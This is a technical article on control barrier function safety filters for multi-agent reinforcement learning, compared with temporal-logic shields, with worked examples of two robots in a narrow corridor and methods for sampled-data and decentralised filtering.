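# Control barrier functions for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, compared with temporal-logic shields

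## Why agents that learn together need a safety filter

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its applications include traffic management and autonomous driving, where a bad action can wreck a machine or injure someone. The usual learning algorithms do not rule out such actions. One remedy is to keep the algorithm unchanged and add a safety filter, a separate component that checks every action before the agents carry it out and changes the unsafe ones.

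Control theory and formal methods (the part of computer science that proves properties of systems) have each produced a safety filter. The barrier filter, from control theory, uses a control barrier function (CBF) and corrects an action by solving a small optimisation problem over a model of the agents' motion. The temporal-logic shield, from formal methods, uses a strategy that a program has computed in advance on a finite model.

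### Learning in a shared environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives the next state and a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This requires exploration, which means the agent must sometimes try actions whose consequences it does not yet know.

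With several agents the standard model is the Markov game. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write it as a tuple $(N, S, \{A^i\}, P, \{R^i\}, \gamma)$. Here $N = \{1,\dots,n\}$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of joint states, and $A^i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$. At step $t$ all agents choose at once, and their choices form the joint action $a_t = (a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)$. The environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and agent $i$ receives its own reward $R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Each agent seeks the policy that maximises

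$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The individual rewards may conflict; in the fully cooperative case all agents share one. Either way, the next state and everybody's reward depend on the joint action, so no agent can work out from its own choice alone what will happen.

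In the example used below, two robots drive towards each other in a corridor 6 metres long and too narrow for them to pass. Robot 1 comes from the left, at position $p_1$, and robot 2 comes from the right, at $p_2$, with $p_1 < p_2$. Each has its own learned policy, which chooses a velocity between −1 and 1 metre per second (positive means rightward), and each earns a reward for reaching the far end. One robot has to back out before the other can get through. Their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart, so the safe set is the set of states where $h(x) = p_2 - p_1 - 1 \geq 0$. A temporal-logic shield needs a finite model, so for the shield the corridor is a row of six one-metre cells in which each robot can move left, move right or stay. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use nearly the same grid as their running example.

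The Markov game as written assumes that every agent sees the whole joint state, but real robots seldom can. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sorts MARL methods by what information agents have during training and execution. A designer can train and run the team as a single agent, but the joint action space then grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four robots with five moves each have 625 joint actions. At the other extreme, each agent learns alone from its own data.

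The most common arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, lies in between. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm has access to the joint state and all agents' actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agent $i$ draws its action from a local policy, $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, where $o_i$ is its own observation, while a central critic $Q_i(s, a_1,\dots,a_N)$ estimates how good the joint action was. The critic is used only during training. MADDPG, discussed below, works this way.

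A safety filter that needs the joint state and joint action can run in a simulator, but it may not be able to run once the robots are in a real corridor with no central computer.

### What a collision penalty can and cannot do

A penalty in the reward is the obvious way to make learning agents avoid collisions, but the agents have to collide to learn about it. In the six-cell grid of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, an agent receives 10 for reaching an end cell and −1 for a collision, and the algorithm has no information about either reward until an agent receives it. Collisions during training are harmless in a simulator, but on hardware they can destroy robots.

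Even if crashes early in training are acceptable, the collision penalty is only one term in the total reward, and the best policy trades it off against the others. In their larger experiments, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues subtracted 1 per move and 30 per collision between agents, and gave 100 for arrival. A shortcut that saves six moves at a one-in-ten risk of a collision is then worth taking, because it gains 6 and loses 3 on average. If the penalty is ten times larger, that shortcut is no longer worth taking, but one that saves six moves at a one-in-a-hundred risk is, by the same margin. No finite penalty reduces the acceptable risk to zero, and if the penalty is high enough, the expected loss from collisions on the way exceeds the 100 for arriving.

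The experiments bear this out. On four grid maps with two agents each, the team raised the cost of a collision step by step. Under independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and ignores the others, a higher cost did not reliably produce collision-free evaluation runs, and it did make the agents slower to reach their targets. On two of the maps they gave up on reaching the targets at all. CQ-learning, an algorithm that takes the other agent into account only where conflicts arise, did much better, yet it still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in evaluation after 1,000 training episodes. (The evaluation kept 5% random exploration, so some of these collisions may come from random moves and not from the learned policies.)

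Four agents trained with MADDPG collided about 207 times over 20,000 training episodes in one navigation task and 14,419 times in another. The collision penalty there was a weak −1 against a reward based on distance to the target, and a stronger penalty would probably have lowered the larger count. The same algorithm with shields had no collisions in either task.

Learning together adds a difficulty that a single robot among moving obstacles would not face, because each agent's teammates change their behaviour as it learns. As Amato explains, an independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment, so its value estimates depend on how they acted during training. If the teammates' policies were fixed, this would be an ordinary single-agent problem. Because they are also learning, the problem keeps changing for every agent, which may prevent independent Q-learning from converging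 at all. For example, robot 1 may learn that robot 2 always backs out, and stop slowing down. If an update to robot 2's policy then makes it hold its ground, what robot 1 learned about collisions no longer applies. Centralised training may help, since the critic is given the other agents' actions, but MADDPG trains centrally and still produced the 14,419 collisions.

Amato also points out a problem that remains even after perfect convergence. In the corridor, having robot 1 go and robot 2 back out is as good as the reverse. Each robot looks only at the values of its own actions and may rate going and backing out equally. It can't tell from those values which arrangement the other robot has settled on, so both may go.

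Training can also fail in more ordinary ways. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) lists several: the designer may overlook something when writing the reward, and a policy trained on a correct reward can still misbehave in states unlike those it was trained on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem et al., 2024) concludes more generally that penalties don't guarantee safety even after learning, when the agent has stopped exploring and takes the action it rates best.

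### A bound on the average, or a rule for every step

A more careful approach takes safety out of the reward and makes it a constraint. In the constrained Markov game, which Amato describes, each agent has a cost function $C^i$ and a threshold $d_i$ besides its reward, and the team must maximise return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C^i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \leq d_i .$$

This is a bound on expected cost. If each collision costs 1 and the threshold is 0.01, then, ignoring discounting, a policy that crashes once in a hundred episodes satisfies it. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines safety more strictly, requiring a system that starts in the safe set to be there at every later time, $\mathbf{x}(t) \in \mathcal{S}(t)$ for all $t \geq 0$. For collision avoidance, $\mathcal{S}$ contains the joint states in which every pair of agents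 is a safe distance apart, so a single crash violates the requirement regardless of the average cost.

Setting the threshold to zero closes the gap in theory, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero is zero with probability one. But a learning algorithm estimates the expected cost from experience, and its estimate can't account for violations it has never sampled. Some algorithms handle this better than others. Amato describes one that searches back for a feasible policy whenever an update would break the constraint, and a simpler variant that only approaches feasibility over many updates. Even a constraint written for each time step can end up enforced only in expectation, as in CMIX, an algorithm that converts the constraint into a penalty.

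Methods that bound the expected cost need no model of the robots or their surroundings, an advantage that Krasowski and colleagues stress. Guaranteeing safety at every step, during training and afterwards, requires knowing what an action will lead to before a robot takes it. Where a crash does little damage, bounding the expected cost may well be the better choice.

### What a safety filter does

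The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor, which evaluates the proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces the command if it is unsafe. The learned policy's proposed command is the nominal action. The policy remains free to pursue reward, and the filter replaces only the actions that fail the check.

The check has to look further than the next instant. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the central problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. Suppose the corridor robots drive towards each other at 1 metre per second and can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, so each needs 1 metre to stop. If they start braking when their centres are 2.5 metres apart, they obey the rule at that moment but end up 0.5 metres apart, which is less than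 the required 1 metre. The filter must therefore intervene at 3 metres, because waiting until the distance fell to 1 metre would be too late.

Krasowski and colleagues define a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the filter can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. An action is verified if every state it could lead to is shown to be safe and to have at least one verified action. If the robots start in a state with a verified action and always take verified actions, then by induction every state they reach is safe and has another verified action. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The guarantee also requires a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system. This model can often be cruder than the one needed for planning, but if it leaves out something the robots can do, the guarantee no longer holds.

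With such a check, a filter can act in three ways. Suppose robot 1's policy proposes 1 metre per second, but only velocities up to 0.4 metres per second are safe.

**Replacement** swaps the unsafe action for another, $\tilde a = \psi(s)$, which need not be related to the original. The new action may be a random safe action or a fixed failsafe manoeuvre that stops the robot.

**Projection** looks for the safe action closest to the nominal one,

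$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1,$$

so the robot drives at 0.4. This presupposes a sensible measure of distance between actions, which a list of discrete moves may not have.

**Masking** works before the choice and not after it. The filter removes the unsafe actions from the menu, and the policy spreads its probability over what is left:

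$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)},$$

where $A_\varphi(s)$ is the set of verified actions. In the six-cell corridor, a policy that gives 0.7 to moving right, 0.2 to staying and 0.1 to moving left would, with "right" masked, stay with probability two thirds and move left with probability one third. The filter has to know all the safe actions in advance for this, or at least a good share of them, whereas replacement can make do with one.

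### Barrier filters, shields, and the word "shield"

Barrier filters are projection methods. They move the nominal action to the closest one that satisfies a limit on how fast $h$ may fall, and leave it unchanged if it already does. Krasowski and colleagues classify the original temporal-logic shield for reinforcement learning as a replacement method, but shields can also use masking. Koenighofer and colleagues call the two versions post-shielding, which overwrites an unsafe action, and pre-shielding, which gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from.

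The distinction between the two methods is less clear with several agents. When the centralised shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues corrects a joint action, it chooses a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. This is also a projection if distance is measured by the number of agents whose actions change. The real difference is how the methods establish that an action is safe. Control barrier functions use an inequality on a continuous model of the motion, while temporal-logic shields use a game solved in advance on a finite model.

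Papers differ in what they call a shield. Garg and colleagues treat "shielding" and "safety filter" as synonyms, with sections on "control barrier function-based shielding" and "automata-based shielding", the latter being the temporal-logic kind. Koenighofer and colleagues use "shield" more narrowly, for something an algorithm computes from a formal specification and an abstract model of the environment. Comparing the two methods requires the narrow sense, in which "shield" alone means a temporal-logic shield. The name "model predictive shielding" is then misleading, because that method uses no temporal logic. It simulates a backup policy, such as braking to a standstill, and switches to it when the nominal action would leave the backup policy unable to reach safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews it alongside a barrier-function method that also relies on a backup policy.

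When both policies propose full speed ahead in the corridor, a barrier filter would compare the gap between the robots with their closing speed and reduce their velocities by the smallest amount that meets its condition. A shield would look up the two cells the robots occupy and check whether the proposed pair of moves could lead to a collision, immediately or later. If so, it would substitute a pair that its precomputed strategy permits, such as one where a robot stays in place.

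## How a barrier function corrects an unsafe action

A barrier filter predicts the effect of an action from a model of the motion, usually a control-affine system:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u .$$

Here $x$ is the joint state of all the agents, $\dot x$ is its rate of change, and $u$ is the joint action. The drift $f(x)$ is the motion without any action, and $g(x)$ turns actions into motion. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action enters linearly, which keeps the filter's computation simple. For the two corridor robots, the state is the pair of positions and the action is the pair of velocities, so the drift is zero and $\dot p_1 = u_1$, $\dot p_2 = u_2$.

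By the chain rule, the function $h$ that defines the safe set changes at the rate

$$\dot h(x,u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u, \qquad L_f h = \nabla h \cdot f, \quad L_g h = \nabla h \cdot g ,$$

where the first term comes from the drift and the second from the action.

### A limit on how fast h may fall

The CBF condition keeps $h$ from becoming negative by limiting how fast it can decrease, and the limit tightens as $h$ approaches zero. A cruder rule would forbid any decrease in $h$, but this would stop the robots in the corridor from approaching each other at all, even from opposite ends.

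Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a CBF on a region $D$ containing the safe set if

$$\sup_{u \in U}\big[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u\big] \geq -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in D .$$

At every state, some action in $U$ must satisfy $\dot h + \alpha(h) \geq 0$, where $h$ is the barrier function and $U$ is the set of actions the robots can physically carry out. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing with $\alpha(0) = 0$, and the simplest choice is multiplication by a positive constant.

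Suppose $h$ is a CBF and its gradient is nonzero wherever $h = 0$. The theorem is that any Lipschitz continuous controller that always picks such an action makes the safe set forward invariant. (Lipschitz continuous means that the action changes at most in proportion to the change in the state. The requirement ensures that the equation of motion has exactly one solution.)

For a constant $\alpha$ the proof takes one line. Multiply the condition by $e^{\alpha t}$ and it becomes

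$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(e^{\alpha t} h(x(t))\Big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h + \alpha h\big) \geq 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(x(t)) \geq e^{-\alpha t}\,h(x(0)) .$$

If $h$ starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. For a general $\alpha$, the condition at the boundary, where $h = 0$, becomes $\dot h \geq -\alpha(0) = 0$. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system with this property at every boundary point cannot leave the set.

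The condition also moves the robots back toward the safe set if they leave it. If a gust or a sensor error leaves them slightly too close together, $h$ is negative and $-\alpha(h)$ is positive, so the condition forces $h$ to rise again. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how well this property holds when the model of the motion is somewhat wrong.

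The converse also holds when the safe set is closed and bounded and its boundary is regular in the sense above. If some control law keeps the system inside such a set, then $h$ satisfies the CBF condition on it for some $\alpha$. The condition therefore doesn't exclude any such set that a controller could keep safe, although a particular $\alpha$ can still reject harmless actions, as in the corridor example.

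### The quadratic program, worked in the corridor

The filter takes the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$ and solves

$$u^\ast = \arg\min_{u \in U}\ \tfrac12\,\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \geq -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

The cost is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program (QP). Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point to the efficient real-time solvers for QPs as the main attraction of this form. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, the filter does not even need a solver. Let

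$$s = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u_{\text{nom}} + \alpha(h(x))$$

be the amount by which the nominal action meets the condition. If $s \geq 0$, the action passes unchanged. If $s < 0$, the closest permitted action is

$$u^\ast = u_{\text{nom}} - \frac{s}{\|L_g h(x)\|^2}\,L_g h(x)^{\top} .$$

Now put robot 1 at 0 metres and robot 2 at 2 metres. For this calculation the robots are smaller than before and need only 0.5 metres between their centres, so $h = p_2 - p_1 - 0.5 = 1.5$ metres. The gap changes at the rate $\dot h = u_2 - u_1$, and with $\alpha = 1$ per second the condition is

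$$u_2 - u_1 \geq -1.5, \qquad \text{a closing speed of at most 1.5 metres per second.}$$

The two policies output velocities of +1 and −1 metres per second, so the robots would approach each other at 2 metres per second. The barrier condition allows at most 1.5, so the nominal action violates it by 0.5 and $s = -0.5$. Dividing this shortfall of 0.5 by 2, the squared length of $L_g h = (-1, 1)$, gives a correction of $0.25 \times (-1, 1)$, which changes the velocities to +0.75 and −0.75 metres per second.

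Both robots slow down by the same amount because the correction minimizes the sum of their squared speed changes. Slowing only one robot by 0.5 would also satisfy the condition, but the sum would be 0.25 instead of 0.125. A designer can help a heavily loaded robot keep its speed by giving its term more weight in the sum.

If both policies keep proposing full speed, the permitted closing speed shrinks with $h$. The distance between the robots is about 1.05 metres after one second and 0.57 metres after three, and it approaches 0.5 metres without ever reaching it. The robots end up face to face and almost at a standstill, which is safe but gets neither of them through the corridor. One policy has to learn to propose backing out, which the filter will allow.

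With $\alpha = 1$, the filter starts to slow two robots moving at full speed when they are 2.5 metres apart, and with $\alpha = 4$, when they are 1 metre apart. Both settings are safe in this model, where a robot can change its velocity instantly, and the larger $\alpha$ interferes less. Real robots take time to brake and real filters run at intervals, which are both reasons to use a smaller $\alpha$.

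With more robots, the filter uses one function per pair, $h_{ij} = \|p_i - p_j\| - D$, where $D$ is the minimum separation. In the plane, each pair's constraint limits only the component of their relative velocity along the line between them, so they can still circle each other. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, train teams with a filter of this kind. One QP contains the constraints for all pairs, obstacles and walls. For velocity-controlled robots inside the safe set, the QP always has a solution because standing still satisfies every constraint. Solving the QP requires every agent's state and proposed action, and dividing it among the robots is a separate problem.

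### From barrier certificates to robot teams

Nagumo's theorem and the barrier certificates introduced in the 2000s both concern systems without inputs. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that is at most zero on the initial states, positive on the unsafe states, and never increasing along any motion of the system. If $B$ exists, no motion leads from an initial state to an unsafe one. The certificate verifies a finished controller but provides no rule for correcting an action.

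The first versions with a control input required an action with $\dot h \geq 0$ everywhere in the safe set. This is the crude rule from above, and it makes every level of $h$ a barrier. The modern condition dates from a 2014 conference paper by Ames and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps a set speed unless it gets too close to the car ahead. That paper used a reciprocal barrier function, such as $1/h$, which grows to infinity at the boundary. The extended version, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2017), added the form used here, where $h$ reaches zero at the boundary. This form avoids very large numbers in an embedded controller and remains defined if the system leaves the safe set.

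In the cruise controller, the QP had a soft constraint to reach the set speed, which it could relax by incurring a penalty, and a hard constraint to keep a safe distance. In reinforcement learning, the learned policy replaces the soft constraint.

Borrmann, Wang and colleagues (2015) applied the method to robot swarms in *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior*. They placed the barrier filter beneath an existing coordination law, as a low-level controller that guarantees the robots do not collide. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that uses the same idea. Outside users can program its robots remotely, and the operators cannot check every program in advance, so a filter constrains the velocity commands. In one demonstration, ten small robots swapped positions with the filter active. The method does not require the nominal action to be sensible, so it also suits a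 policy early in training.

### Robots that cannot stop at once

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) developed the best-known multi-robot version in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*. They model robots controlled by acceleration commands, because a robot that could stop instantly would have little trouble avoiding collisions.

The filter described so far stops working when the agents command accelerations instead of velocities. The distance function $h = p_2 - p_1 - D$ still has the derivative $\dot h = v_2 - v_1$, but the velocities are now part of the state, and the commands $u_1$ and $u_2$ appear only in the second derivative, $\ddot h = u_2 - u_1$. The relative degree of $h$ is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears, which is one for velocity commands and two for acceleration commands. At relative degree two, $L_g h$ is zero,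 so the CBF condition does not depend on the action, and in a given state either every action satisfies it or none does.

A high-order CBF, a construction that Gadipudi and colleagues credit to Xiao and Belta (2019), applies the condition twice. Define

$$\psi_1 = \dot h + \alpha_1 h \qquad \text{and require} \qquad \dot\psi_1 + \alpha_2 \psi_1 \geq 0 .$$

The requirement keeps $\psi_1$ nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. But $\psi_1 \geq 0$ is the ordinary CBF condition for $h$, so $h$ stays nonnegative as well. Written out for the corridor,

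$$u_2 - u_1 \geq -(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)(v_2 - v_1) - \alpha_1\alpha_2\,h ,$$

which is linear in the accelerations and goes into the QP as before. The robots must now start in a smaller set, where both $h$ and $\psi_1$ are nonnegative. An earlier variant, the exponential CBF, arrives at the same inequality through the standard tools of linear control: Ames and colleagues, in their 2019 overview, choose the constants by placing the poles of a linear system for $h$ and its derivatives. The poles must be real and negative, and the starting state limits how they may be chosen.

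Wang and colleagues instead build the velocity into the barrier function. Let $b_i$ be the largest acceleration of robot $i$, and suppose two robots approach each other at closing speed $c > 0$ along the line between them. If both brake as hard as they can, the closing speed falls at the rate $b_i + b_j$ and reaches zero after $c/(b_i + b_j)$ seconds. In that time the distance $d$ between them shrinks by

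$$\int_0^{c/(b_i+b_j)} \big(c - (b_i+b_j)t\big)\,dt = \frac{c^2}{2(b_i+b_j)} .$$

They stay at least $D$ apart if $d - c^2/2(b_i+b_j) \geq D$. Solving for $c$ gives the largest closing speed from which they can still stop in time, and the barrier function is the difference between that speed and the actual one:

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{2(b_i + b_j)(d - D)} \;-\; c .$$

When the robots are moving apart, $c$ is negative and $h_{ij}$ is positive, so the same formula works whether they are approaching or separating. Because $h_{ij}$ contains the velocities, its first derivative contains the accelerations, so its relative degree is one.

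Take again the corridor robots that each drive at 1 metre per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. With a minimum separation of 1 metre, the filter had to intervene at 3 metres. With 0.5 metres, the boundary $h_{ij} = 0$ lies at 2.5 metres. The CBF condition for this function is

$$u_2 - u_1 \geq \frac{(b_1+b_2)\,c}{\sqrt{2(b_1+b_2)(d-D)}} - \alpha(h_{12}) .$$

At 3 metres, with a constant $\alpha$ of 1, the barrier condition requires each robot to brake at about 0.33 metres per second squared. At 2.5 metres, the fraction equals $b_1 + b_2$, which is 1, and $\alpha(0)$ is zero, so both robots must brake as hard as they can.

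Wang and colleagues use $\alpha(h) = \gamma h^3$ instead of a constant multiple. A cube is much smaller than a linear function near zero and much larger far from it, so this filter leaves the actions of distant robots unchanged and becomes strict close to the boundary. In the plane, the inequality gains terms for the sideways part of the relative velocity but stays linear in the accelerations. Wang and colleagues treat an obstacle moving at constant velocity as a robot that takes no action, so the real robot must do all the braking. An earlier paper, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016), applies the same barrier to teams that mix agile and cumbersome robots, since each pair has its own sum $b_i + b_j$.

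### Candidate and valid barrier functions

A function that is positive in the states considered safe is only a candidate CBF until someone has shown that every one of those states leaves a permitted action. The corridor's distance function is a valid CBF for robots that take velocity commands, because they can always stand still. For robots that take acceleration commands, it is only a candidate, because its set includes states where a violation is already unavoidable, such as two robots exactly 0.5 metres apart and still moving closer. Choosing a different $\alpha$ would not remove those states from the set.

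High-order conditions have the same problem once accelerations have limits. Set $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$ and let the robots close at 2 metres per second from a distance of 2.5 metres. Then $h = 2$ and $\psi_1 = 0$, so the state belongs to the smaller set, but the condition requires a relative acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and the robots can produce only 1. Lowering $\alpha_1$ to 0.5 fixes this, because the required acceleration never exceeds $\alpha_1$ times the closing speed, which is at most 2 metres per second. However, robots closing at top speed must then be at least 4.5 metres apart, while the braking-distance barrier lets them come within 2.5. The high-order condition as written makes the permitted speed increase linearly with distance, whereas stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Ames, Xu and colleagues noted at the time that their construction for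 higher relative degrees may no longer be valid when actions are limited, and they called the design of CBFs for that case an open question.

The 2019 overview gives one general recipe for a valid function. Start from a function $\rho$ that is nonnegative in the allowed states, and choose an evasive manoeuvre $\beta$, such as braking or swerving. Then set

$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \geq 0}\ \rho\big(\phi_\beta(\tau, x)\big),$$

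where $\phi_\beta(\tau,x)$ is the state reached from $x$ after $\tau$ seconds of the manoeuvre. A state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would never leave the allowed set. Under smoothness conditions this $h$ is a CBF, and the manoeuvre itself is always a permitted action. For two robots, with full braking as the manoeuvre and distance as $\rho$, the recipe gives the same safe set as the braking-distance barrier.

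For most systems, no formula exists for the infimum. A designer can approximate it by simulation, but the QP also needs the gradient of $h$, and computing that numerically becomes computationally demanding as the state's dimension grows. If the dynamics are polynomial, a program can search for a polynomial $h$ and check the CBF condition by writing certain expressions as sums of squares. Because some of the unknowns multiply each other, the search has to alternate between them, and the safe set it finds may be smaller than necessary. Guerrier and colleagues say barrier functions are learned from data because valid ones take effort to build and the largest possible safe set is not known in advance.

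A barrier function that is valid for each pair of robots is not necessarily valid for the whole team, since a robot squeezed between two others cannot accelerate away from both at once. Wang and colleagues therefore call $h_{ij}$ a candidate barrier function, and they prove that the team is safe if the controller satisfies all the pairwise constraints. The theorem does not guarantee that a joint action satisfying them all exists, so feasibility must be treated separately.

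### A continuous proof and a controller that acts at intervals

The invariance theorem assumes that the action satisfies the CBF condition at every instant. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the filter would therefore have to solve its QP infinitely fast. A real filter solves it once per control period and holds the resulting action until the next, so it checks the condition only at the start of each period.

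Suppose the robots in the corridor again take velocity commands, with $\alpha = 20$ per second and a control period of 0.1 seconds. At $h = 0.1$ metres, the condition permits a closing speed of 2 metres per second. At that speed, the gap shrinks by 0.2 metres in one control period, which leaves the robots 0.1 metres closer than the minimum separation.

One remedy is to write the condition for steps from the start:

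$$h(x_{k+1}) \geq (1 - \lambda)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \lambda \leq 1 .$$

After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\lambda)^k$ times its initial value, so it never becomes negative at a sampling instant. With $\lambda = \alpha\,\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the control period, the discrete condition matches the continuous one in the corridor. For $\alpha = 1$ and a period of 0.1 seconds, $h$ may fall by at most a tenth per step, from 1.5 to 1.35 metres, which again means a closing speed of at most 1.5 metres per second. The failing example had $\lambda = 2$, outside the permitted range. The proof by induction does not assume continuity, so it also covers an exploring policy in reinforcement learning, which draws its actions at random and is not a continuous function of the state.

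However, $h(x_{k+1})$ usually depends nonlinearly on the action, so the filter has to solve a nonlinear program, which Brunke and colleagues consider harder to run in real time. The filter can avoid the nonlinear program when it constrains distances between velocity-controlled robots. Distance is a convex function of position, so its linear approximation never overestimates it. Gadipudi and colleagues use this to show that the linear constraint in their QP implies the discrete condition exactly if $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is below 1. The same argument covers every moment between two samples if the robots hold the commanded velocity.

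For other systems, meeting either condition at the samples does not guarantee safety in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, close the gap by adding a margin. In their least conservative analytical version the filter requires

$$\dot h(x_k, u_k) \geq -\frac{\lambda}{\Delta t}\,h(x_k) + \frac{\Delta t}{2}\,\eta ,$$

where $\eta \geq 0$ is a bound on how fast $\dot h$ can itself fall during one period. After a time $\tau$ within the period, $h$ has lost at most $\tfrac12\eta\tau^2$ more than its initial rate would suggest. Substituting the condition gives

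$$h(x(t_k + \tau)) \geq \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda\tau}{\Delta t}\Big)h(x_k) + \frac{\eta\,\tau}{2}\,(\Delta t - \tau) ,$$

and neither term is negative for $\tau$ between 0 and $\Delta t$. The constraint stays linear in the action, so the filter is still a QP. The cost is a strip along the boundary, $\eta\,\Delta t^2/2\lambda$ wide in units of $h$, where the filter makes $h$ rise even though the state is safe. At a fixed $\lambda$, halving the control period cuts the strip to a quarter. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half that of a method based on Lipschitz constants, which in turn improves on earlier work. In simulations of a wheeled robot among obstacles and of a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, their filters completed tasks that an earlier, more cautious method could not.

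Other work changes what the filter guarantees or how it guarantees it. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts small violations and proves that a slightly enlarged safe set is forward invariant if the sampling error is small enough. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares $h$ at the start and end of each sampling period and adds a margin proportional to the period. This method guarantees safety at all times and never differentiates $h$, so the designer doesn't need to know the relative degree.

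A short control period does not guarantee safety by itself. Brunke and colleagues simulated a linear model identified from quadrotor data, with an ellipse as the safe set and a period of one millisecond, and the filtered system still left the set. On a line through the ellipse, $L_g h$ is zero, so every action satisfies the condition and the filter passes the nominal action unchanged. Close to the line, the filter permits very large actions. One of their fixes adds a term to the cost that pulls the action towards a known safe controller as $L_g h$ shrinks. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several CBFs and derives an upper limit on the control period. The distance constraints between robots do not fail in this way, because in the QP of Gadipudi and colleagues the vector that multiplies the joint action has length $\sqrt2$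 for every pair of agents, whether the commands are velocities or accelerations.

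## How the constraints are divided among agents

The barrier filter described so far is a single QP for the whole team, so it needs every agent's state and proposed action. It has one constraint per pair of agents, or $n(n-1)/2$, so 20 robots need 190 constraints. Wang and colleagues treat this centralised filter only as a starting point because it scales poorly and makes the whole team depend on one computer.

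Many of the 190 constraints have no effect at any given moment. Wang and colleagues prove that robot $i$ can ignore every robot farther away than

$$D + \frac{1}{2(b_i+b_{\min})}\left(\sqrt[3]{\frac{2(b_i+b_{\max})}{\gamma}} + v_i + v_{\max}\right)^2 ,$$

where $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest acceleration limits in the team, $v_i$ is the robot's own top speed and $v_{\max}$ the highest in the team. Beyond this distance $h_{ij}$ is so large that the pair meets its constraint even if both robots accelerate straight at each other. For robots with a top speed of 1 metre per second, an acceleration limit of 0.5 metres per second squared and a minimum separation of 0.5 metres, the radius is about 5.8 metres with $\gamma = 1$ and 4.0 metres with $\gamma = 8$.

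The smaller QP still needs a central computer, because each remaining constraint contains the actions of two robots. A robot can filter its own actions only if its constraints contain no other robot's actions.

### Splitting a pair constraint

For robots $i$ and $j$, the CBF condition has the form $A_i u_i + A_j u_j \leq q_{ij}$, where $A_i$, $A_j$ and $q_{ij}$ depend on the current state but not on the actions. It splits into

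$$A_i u_i \leq \rho_{ij}\,q_{ij}, \qquad A_j u_j \leq \rho_{ji}\,q_{ij}, \qquad \rho_{ij} + \rho_{ji} = 1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the original, so the pair is safe if each robot satisfies its own inequality. The weights $\rho_{ij}$ and $\rho_{ji}$ are called responsibility shares. Each robot now solves a small QP over its own action, with one constraint per neighbour.

In the corridor, the pair condition is $u_1 - u_2 \leq \alpha h$. With $h = 1.5$ metres, $\alpha = 1$ per second and equal shares, each robot may approach the other at up to 0.75 metres per second. The joint QP gives the same speeds if both policies output full speed.

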